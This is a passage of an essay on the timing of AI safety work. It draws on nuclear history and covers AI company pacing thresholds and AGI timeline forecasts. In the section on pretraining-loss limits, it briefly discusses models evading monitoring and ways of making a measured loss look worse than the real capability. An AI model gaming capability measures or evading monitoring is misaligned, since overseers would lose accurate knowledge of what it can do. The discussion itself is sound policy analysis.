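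On average, then, starting now prevents 75% of the loss that finished work would prevent, and waiting prevents 60%. Waiting is worthwhile only if it saves more than 15% of that loss. If the work would avert $100 billion of damage, waiting has to save more than $15 billion. Postponing a research programme is unlikely to save that much, but postponing a halt to the whole AI industry might.

So far this assumes that work done now is as good as work done in three years, when people will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. The answer changes if early work is only half as useful, and it changes by different amounts depending on whether researchers can correct their mistakes along the way:

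| Usefulness of early work | Share of the loss prevented if work starts now | Share prevented if work starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| As useful as later work | 75% | 60% |
| Half as useful, and nobody can correct it | 37.5% | 60% |
| Half as useful for three years, then fully useful | 67.5% | 60% |

In the middle row, waiting is clearly better. If researchers get only one attempt, early work has to be at least 80% as useful as later work (0.60 / 0.75) to be worth starting now. In the last row, researchers make a year and a half of progress in the first three years, then change course and finish in year seven and a half. The chance of crossing the threshold by then is about 32.5%, so starting now is still better, but its advantage is half as large as before. Real research is usually more like the last row, because people who find that their approach is wrong seldom continue with it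 for another three years.

Someone who waits should also expect the risk to rise. If no model has crossed the threshold by year three, the chance that one will do so in the next six years is (40 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 33%. A person who put the work off because a 25% risk seemed tolerable will then face that larger risk. The best reason to wait is that three years of evidence might change the forecast, in either direction.

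### Which work to do early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Global Priorities Project, explains why early work might be worth less. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to tackle it, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. A researcher could spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that some other danger mattered more, or that industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought early research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

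Ord thought some kinds of work were more valuable if done early. Changing direction is easier before a movement has trained hundreds of specialists in the wrong subject. Skills and political influence last, and an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, although he was unsure how many years' head start this required. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting, and leaving most research on specific dangers until afterwards.

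That advice depended on when Ord expected human-level AI. He relied on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. By the same reasoning, anyone who now expects AGI within ten years should favour direct research. Ord was right, though, that it is hard to see far in advance which work will be useful. Much of the technical safety research of 2014 was mathematics about idealised agents, and companies use little of it on today's language models. One reader replied to Ord that a movement needs interesting research to attract recruits, and that people learn things by trying that they would not learn by planning. Ord had already accepted some early research for those reasons.

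A year later a colleague, Cotton-Barratt (2015), argued for more direct work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared the value of a little extra work on AI that arrives within 20 years with that of the same work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra month of work is therefore worth more if AI comes soon, because people will have done much less work by then.

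His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of soon-work / value of later-work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (usefulness of soon-work / usefulness of later-work) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as a late one, but by their estimates preparing for it was about three times as valuable, mainly because they expected the later problem to get ten times as much attention.

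The result reverses in a second model, where work done today attracts more work tomorrow and both efforts keep growing exponentially. In that model only the chances and the amount of past work matter, and the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Multiplying the lowest estimates for the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150, a range too wide to set a budget. But under almost any choice of numbers, only people working before an early arrival can prepare for it, while far more people will have time to prepare for a late one.

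Cotton-Barratt also suspected that embarrassment leads people to neglect early-arrival scenarios. If someone works for twenty years on a scenario with a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, it will usually look afterwards as if the chance had been zero and the work wasted.

Donors face the same choice with money. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled how fast they should spend and concluded that they should probably be spending more now. It named the FTX Foundation as an important funder. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022, which shows that money can disappear while donors wait to spend it.

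A more recent reason to wait is that advanced AI might do the safety work itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, accepts this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand now will achieve little. But better AI won't necessarily shorten the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, replace a chief executive or educate officials. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power over a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

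### Nuclear dangers that physicists met in time

The physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, approached the dangerous point, k = 1, in steps small enough to measure. A pile with k below 1 multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. The reciprocal of the neutron count therefore falls towards zero as k approaches 1. Fermi's team plotted this reciprocal as they added layers of uranium and graphite, so they could predict which layer would make the pile large enough to reach k = 1. On the day they started the reactor, they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time and checked that the count levelled off as expected after each pull. Before the final pull, Fermi announced that the count would keep rising.

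*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, until Fermi shut the reactor down. The reaction grew this slowly only because some neutrons are delayed. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission come out at once, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay seconds or even a minute later. Fermi had raised k only to 1.0006, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed neutrons, and the delay limited how fast it grew.

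Because some neutrons were delayed, an average generation took roughly a tenth of a second. If every neutron had been released immediately, a generation would have taken about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have grown 16,000-fold in about 16 seconds. A team in Washington had discovered delayed neutrons early in 1939, nearly four years before Fermi's team needed them to control a reactor.

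A pile of natural uranium could not have exploded like an atomic bomb, so *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* overstates the danger when it describes the gap of 0.65% as the margin between a reactor and an explosion. But the pile could have burned and scattered radioactive material over Chicago, because it stood under the stands of a university stadium. General Groves had ordered a building outside the city, but it was not ready. Arthur Compton, who ran the project there, did not ask the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse.

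The page fairly credits the lack of an accident to Fermi's understanding rather than to paperwork. It also concedes that he could have been wrong, citing Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test. The bomb was three times as powerful as expected because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would do nothing. Fermi had his control rods and calculations in place before k reached 1, but not a site that would be safe if the calculations were wrong.

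Physicists had to rule out one danger of the atomic bomb before the first test, because they could not have learned from the failure. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that a bomb might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei began to fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found that some of Teller's assumptions were wrong. The heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so any burning would die out. Physicists checked this again before the Trinity test, three years after Teller raised the question. Even so, a 1946 write-up of the analysis recommended further work because some of the nuclear data were poor. A handful of theorists did the analysis, using almost none of the bomb programme's resources.

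### Nuclear dangers that they met too late

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was building a wall of heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how well they reflected neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick onto the core, k rose above 1, and he received a dose of radiation that killed him in 25 days. Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the shell partly open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second death, and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

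By then physicists had understood criticality for years and could have built the remote equipment sooner, but no rule barred them from doing the experiment without it. Early safety research would not have saved either man unless somebody had also built the equipment and required people to use it.

There was no agreement on international control of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. Bohr saw the need for one, and he met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to urge them to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. In September the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and have Bohr's activities investigated. The first formal American plan for international control came in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 26 years after Bohr met Churchill, and it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

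An approach to Stalin in 1944 might well have failed too. His spies had already told him about the project, and he wanted a bomb of his own. In any case, if a treaty takes decades, governments could not have finished one in the fifteen months between Bohr's first meeting and Hiroshima.

### What Szilard's early start achieved

Szilard's five-year head start had modest direct results. He spent much of it on the wrong elements, as Ord's point about nearsightedness would lead us to expect, and his patent contained little the Admiralty could use. But his preparation probably saved a few months, because when he heard about fission, he knew at once which experiment mattered and borrowed $2,000 to rent the radium for it.

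Szilard also tried to stop physicists from publishing results that would help Germany. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that they might need to keep results on neutrons secret. Fermi eventually agreed to hold back his own paper, but Joliot's team published in March. When Szilard's friends pressed for an agreement, Joliot answered in April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about neutron research in Washington. That research had revealed delayed neutrons, which make reactors controllable, so secrecy a few weeks earlier might have hidden the discovery.

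Joliot's team published its neutron count on 22 April. Two days later a pair of chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

The second attempt to withhold results went better. In 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists set up a committee to screen papers before publication. Turner held back his paper on plutonium, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the absorption in 1941, but his figure was much too high. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce, instead of graphite. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed Bothe's mistake, though historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered.

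Asking colleagues to withhold their results takes little effort, but in 1939 one unwilling laboratory was enough to make the request useless. By 1940 Szilard's colleagues had been discussing the idea for a year, and the war had made it acceptable. Although the 1939 campaign failed, it probably helped the later one.

Szilard's other efforts, meant to protect against a German bomb, brought the danger closer by helping to produce an American one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic faces a milder version of this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) concedes that a company has more influence on others' safety practices if it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the field.

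### Thresholds in AI companies' commitments

In their safety frameworks, AI companies promise to have certain protections ready before a model becomes too capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. To see how close a model is to having this ability, testers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed.

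Anthropic had to act on such a promise in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for helping novices with such weapons, although it had not shown that the model had. It released the model with stronger protections against theft and with filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. Anthropic had first described the threshold in September 2023, when it published its framework, and it had the protections in place about 20 months later. But about a week before the release, the company revised its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

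In 2026 attention turned to AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole industry sped up that much, a capability forecast to arrive in nine years would arrive in four and a half. Safety research might speed up too, but mostly where AI can do the work.

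On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Unlike the 2025 decision, this delay was not prompted by a model nearing a particular limit. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents", and reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the protections aren't good enough by January.

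Slowing AI down has the same effect as starting safety work earlier. If everyone delays the threshold by d years, the chance of being too late falls from F(L) to F(L − d). For the forecaster above, a three-year slowdown would cut that chance from 25% to 10%. A six-week slowdown would cut it by about 0.6 percentage points, and by less if only one company waits.

People who work on the problem disagree about how much lead time safety work needs, and therefore about how much delay is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) answers that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with safety research. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development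 while the United States seeks an international deal.

A slowdown tied to a capability threshold also requires a way to measure capability. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed common measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

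凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) [Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit] gives Kaplan's figures. On Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its o1 scored 142.5, though their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worried that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He suggested also tracking the finished model's ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

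Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of such cheating in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could catch up very quickly if it were lifted. They still support the proposal, because even a flawed standard would gain time and companies could improve it.

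### Objections to starting early

Early work has often been misdirected, as the safety research of 2014 and Szilard's work on beryllium suggest. This is a good argument against large, inflexible programmes, since by the arithmetic, work that nobody can correct has to be nearly as useful as later work. It is a weaker argument against work that doesn't depend on guessing the design of future systems. Protecting models from theft, training independent testers and learning to measure dangerous abilities should be useful for almost any kind of AGI.

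People may also recognise a threshold only after a model has crossed it. Fermi could measure how close k was to 1, but nobody has found a comparable number for AI. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet they and Anthropic's own staff remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the most informative evidence from the published version, so outsiders are even less able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

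The usual approach is to act before the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model had reached it. That means accepting false alarms, and companies in a race will be tempted to reduce them by moving the threshold. But uncertainty about where the threshold lies is a reason to have protections ready sooner, because developers can't count on having the last few months before it to prepare.

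Another objection is that engineers learn much about safety from systems in use. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Nobody could have listed those faults in 2014. Nuclear engineers had a similar experience in September 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, reached high power and then shut itself down within a day. A form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing neutrons far more strongly than anyone had expected, and the small reactor in Chicago had never run at high enough power to reveal it.

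The Hanford reactor recovered because engineers from DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists thought it needed. They had left this margin in case something went wrong, without foreseeing the xenon, and they could do that only while designing the reactor. Los Alamos also kept learning from criticality experiments after Slotin's death, with the operators at a safe distance. So people can prepare early and still learn from real systems, as long as the first surprises are survivable.

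In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is wider than the evidence dilemma because it involves how much officials can still change as well as how much they know. If it were a reason for inaction, it would count equally against early and late measures. Collingridge recommended reversible decisions and technologies that stay easy to correct. For AI, this favours rules that expire unless a legislature renews them, and it counts against making hospitals or power grids depend on systems that nobody can switch off.

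*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, over decades, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. It recommends that governments put most of their effort into resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than into keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Better computer security and defences against disease would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and would still be useful if the fears about superintelligence proved wrong. Restricting AI to a few companies could also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

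This is good advice for harms that a society can survive, and following it doesn't require guessing when AGI will arrive. It helps less with harms that allow no recovery, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much less likely than Yudkowsky or Lifland do. But resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals can't train nurses or stock up on protective equipment in the week an epidemic starts, and a power company may need years to replace vulnerable control systems. Although Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Lifland about what to build, much of what they recommend would also have to start before anyone could be sure it was necessary.

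## What past surprises can and cannot say about the date of AGI

How soon any of this work must start depends on when AGI arrives. Solar power came sooner than experts predicted, but fusion and driverless cars did not. Inferring from the history of nuclear energy that AGI will come sooner than experts predict requires assuming both that technologies generally do so and that AGI is like them.

Even if every past technology had arrived earlier than predicted, nobody could work out a date for AGI from that pattern, because current AGI forecasts differ by decades. "Sooner than predicted" would mean before 2027 to some forecasters and before 2050 to others.

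In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when Szilard warned the American government in 1939, he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They say they can't predict the date of dangerous AI either, and write that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. From the history they conclude only that we shouldn't assume a long wait. That conclusion requires AGI to resemble nuclear energy only in that experts know too little to rule out an early arrival, while predicting a date would require a much closer resemblance.

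### Which technologies is AGI like?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. To see how much the choice matters, take a forecast made in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2050, a wait of 24 years. Suppose that the forecaster has misjudged this wait in the same proportion as somebody once misjudged another technology:

| AGI is like | Predicted wait | Actual wait | 2050 becomes |
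|---|---|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb (MAUD Committee, 1941) | 2½ years | 4 years | 2064 |
| The Soviet atomic bomb (CIA, 1949) | 4 years | about 2 months | 2027 |
| Controlled fusion power (Bhabha, 1955) | 20 years | more than 71 years | after 2111 |
| A computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 2120 |
| Half the problems in MATH (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 4 years | 1 year | 2032 |

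Estimates based on nuclear weapons alone put AGI at either 2027 or 2064, depending on which past forecast is used. Using the first bomb as the precedent makes the estimate later, because the committee that gave a date for the bomb expected it too soon. Rutherford can't be included in the table because he gave no date.

Each row rests on a single case, which is too little to forecast AGI from. But people do something similar when they say that "on the outside view" AGI must be near, or far. The outside view originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at how a group of similar cases, called a reference class, turned out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people now use the term for trend lines, deference to experts, hunches about bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He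 guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. There is good evidence that reference classes improve forecasts, but he thinks people wrongly treat that evidence as support for the other methods too.

He reserves "reference class" for a large group of closely similar cases and calls a comparison with a few loosely similar ones an analogy. By that standard, nuclear energy is an analogy for AGI. He also rejects the claim that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. The outside view would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs.

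Kokotajlo wants people to stop using the term "outside view", but one reviewer thought this went too far. The reviewer had often made better forecasts by remembering to take the outside view, and suggested that people simply say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this suggestion sensible but stood by his own. Either rule would improve arguments about AGI, because someone who cites Rutherford would have to say whether they had counted similar cases or picked one.

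Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a historical pattern by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. The interval of less than seven years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb does badly. If Fermi had once forgotten to cover his uranium with the usual sheet, physicists might have found fission in the mid-1930s, when no government needed it to win a war, and the bomb might have taken far longer.

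It is also unclear which event in AI corresponds to the discovery of fission. If it was the 2012 ImageNet result, the seven years that separated fission from the atomic bomb would have ended in 2019, without AGI. If it was GPT-3 in 2020, they would end in 2027. If researchers still lack some vital idea, the seven years haven't begun.

### What nuclear weapons and AGI have in common

A chain reaction has an exact threshold, k = 1, and physicists had a theory that let them estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. AI researchers have no such theory. They can estimate fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not at what point it could do a lawyer's job.

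AGI may also arrive gradually. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see from the valley that the path enters the cloud, but the haze thickens so slowly as they climb that they can't agree on when they entered it. He thinks the haze has already begun, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued existing systems should count as AGI. Seeing the cloud from the valley still helped the hikers plan, because they knew to bring a rope. A forecast of AGI can also help people plan, even if nobody can ever determine whether it got the year right.

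As with nuclear research in the 1940s, a few groups lead AI research and keep some of their results secret, so outsiders forecast with less information than insiders have. For example, METR concluded that faster growth in computing power does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

In its funding, too, AGI is more like the atomic bomb than like fusion. The Manhattan Project got the money its leaders requested, and AI companies have raised far more, while fusion research never got the large budget its planners had in mind. But money reliably brings a date forward only when people know what to build, and researchers still disagree about whether present methods are enough to build AGI.

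Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can inform policy without helping to estimate when AGI will arrive. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, a weapon and the new electricity. In Maas's account, the nuclear comparison draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology to more countries, none of which gives a date. He warns that several analogies are always possible and that any of them can miss a key trait. Here the missing trait is a measurable threshold, which matters much more for estimating a year than for drafting a treaty.

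### Current forecasts, and what they are forecasts of

The recent forecasts concern different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on LEAP about a tightly defined AGI, while Ord forecasts when AI will transform the world. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post by the AI Futures Project, mainly forecasts the automation of AI research.

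| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
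| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI is doubling the pace of science and technology, and could take over the world if its goals were wrong | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
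| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The LEAP figure of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the conditional probabilities gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these numbers, AGI reaches an even chance in about 2057. These results are approximate, because medians taken from separate questions don't combine exactly. LEAP's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

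A forecaster's date for AGI can change by a decade or more depending on how AGI is defined. Before his November forecast, Erdil had given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. But *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth of more than 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. He may have changed his mind between the two answers, but AI could also do all remote work for some years before the economy grew that fast. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett also disagreed about AI itself, since Barnett expected such growth between 2035 and 2040 in the same conversation.

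Ord thinks the usual argument between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, because most careful forecasters give very wide ranges of dates. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. His most likely year was earlier than his median because AGI can't arrive much sooner than next year but could arrive much later.

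People who hear only one year from a forecast don't learn how uncertain it is. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord expects many people to treat the scenario as a failed prediction if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them from a wide range. If experts say a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town beside it can't plan as though it won't erupt, even though it probably won't. In a July interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought the middle or late 2030s quite plausible.

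### Should the dates move earlier?

AI has recently reached benchmarks earlier than most forecasters expected. Some of them have already adjusted their AGI dates in response, so moving every forecast earlier by a similar amount could correct for the same error twice. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 but expects to say 50% next year should say 50% now. A careful forecaster's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and if they always go in one direction, the forecaster has been correcting too little.

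The Metaculus dates of 2049, 2037 and 2033 look as though forecasters corrected too little. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of remote work was 2027, and he then moved it later. When the project found that progress was running at 65% of the pace in its scenario, it calculated that at that rate the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027. By July 2026, new data had raised that figure to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had also moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who had automatically moved this group's dates earlier would sometimes have made them worse.

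Nor does an error about benchmarks carry over directly to AGI. Suppose that a forecaster expects AGI in 2050 and divides what is needed into the skills that benchmarks measure and everything else, such as learning a job over several years. If the rest can start only once AI has the benchmark skills, the forecaster might allow 8 years for those skills and then 16 for the rest. If both can proceed at the same time, the forecaster might allow 8 years for the skills and 24 for the rest. The date then changes like this:

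| What happens | AGI if one follows the other | AGI if both proceed together |
|---|---|---|
| Both take as long as expected | 2050 | 2050 |
| Benchmark skills take half as long | 2046 | 2050 |
| Both take half as long | 2038 | 2038 |

A forecaster who finds that benchmark skills are arriving twice as fast as expected should move their predicted date for AGI twelve years earlier, four years earlier or not at all, depending on what this implies about the other abilities AGI requires.

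Ord thinks the rest could take a long time. He told Wiblin that a superintelligent system straight out of a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate, who is the best applicant for any entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. He guessed that learning a senior job would take between six months and twenty years, depending on the job. Copies that share what they learn could shorten this, though they can't have experience of events that haven't happened yet. The delay matters especially for LEAP's definition, which isn't met until AI outperforms senior professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, including the one that takes longest to learn.

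On the other hand, AI that is good at programming and research can help researchers develop everything else sooner. The AI Futures Project's November forecast relies heavily on this effect. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) [A former OpenAI researcher revises his forecast], METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. It estimated that the overall benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

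Lifland and colleagues had not expected such a large speed-up. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. But METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. Over that range, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at anywhere from an 8% speed-up, which would hardly affect the date of AGI, to one of about 150%. Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that a computer or person can check, unlike much professional work.

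LEAP's dates are probably somewhat too late. The panel answered before the proofs of September and November and before METR's report, and it had underestimated progress on the benchmarks closest to AI research. But there is no formula for calculating how many years too late the dates are. People usually make an arbitrary adjustment instead. In Kokotajlo's example, someone decides that things take longer than people expect and doubles the wait because that "seems good enough". Halving the wait because AI has been surprising would be just as arbitrary.

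### Three ways to get a date

Extending a trend works best over a short period and for the quantity that the trend measures. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also decide what level of that quantity would be enough. The longest 80% time horizon that METR had published by May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a month of work (170 hours) in April 2028 and a year of work (2,000 hours) in June 2029. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach those levels in September 2029 and October 2031. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough even to replace a company's programmers.

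For that reason they began to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. In November they extrapolated several trends to estimate when AI research would be automated, and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them or on figures that Anthropic chose to publish. If those estimates and figures are too high, the methods that use them will all be wrong together.

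An expert panel can consider factors that no trend measures. LEAP also avoids the disputed definition of AGI by asking when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. This forecast can be scored, though the members may take years to agree after a system has met the definition.

However, the panel's answers aren't always consistent. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. They may also have thought less about the trend when asked about a more distant date, which would be worrying in people forecasting AGI.

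Tom Davidson tried a third method in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked how likely that person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

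m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule sets N at 2. Given 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, it puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/81, or 20%. But it also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the first year of research, which is absurd. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1/300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 16/379, or 4.2%.

Davidson chose that figure using four reference classes. One contains 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientists set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, but he allowed for the fact that the list contains only successes. Another contains well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about one in 170 each year. He also reasoned that few technologies have transformed society, and that scientists are now trying to build too many such technologies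 for each to have a high chance of success. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak and that a reasonable person's figure could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

The estimated probability of AGI rises if each step in the calculation is a fixed percentage increase in research or computing power instead of a calendar year, because both were growing fast. Davidson combined these versions and gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". The reply was that this assumption has little effect on the result, which depends mainly on the reference classes. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it leaves the problem of choosing the classes unsolved.

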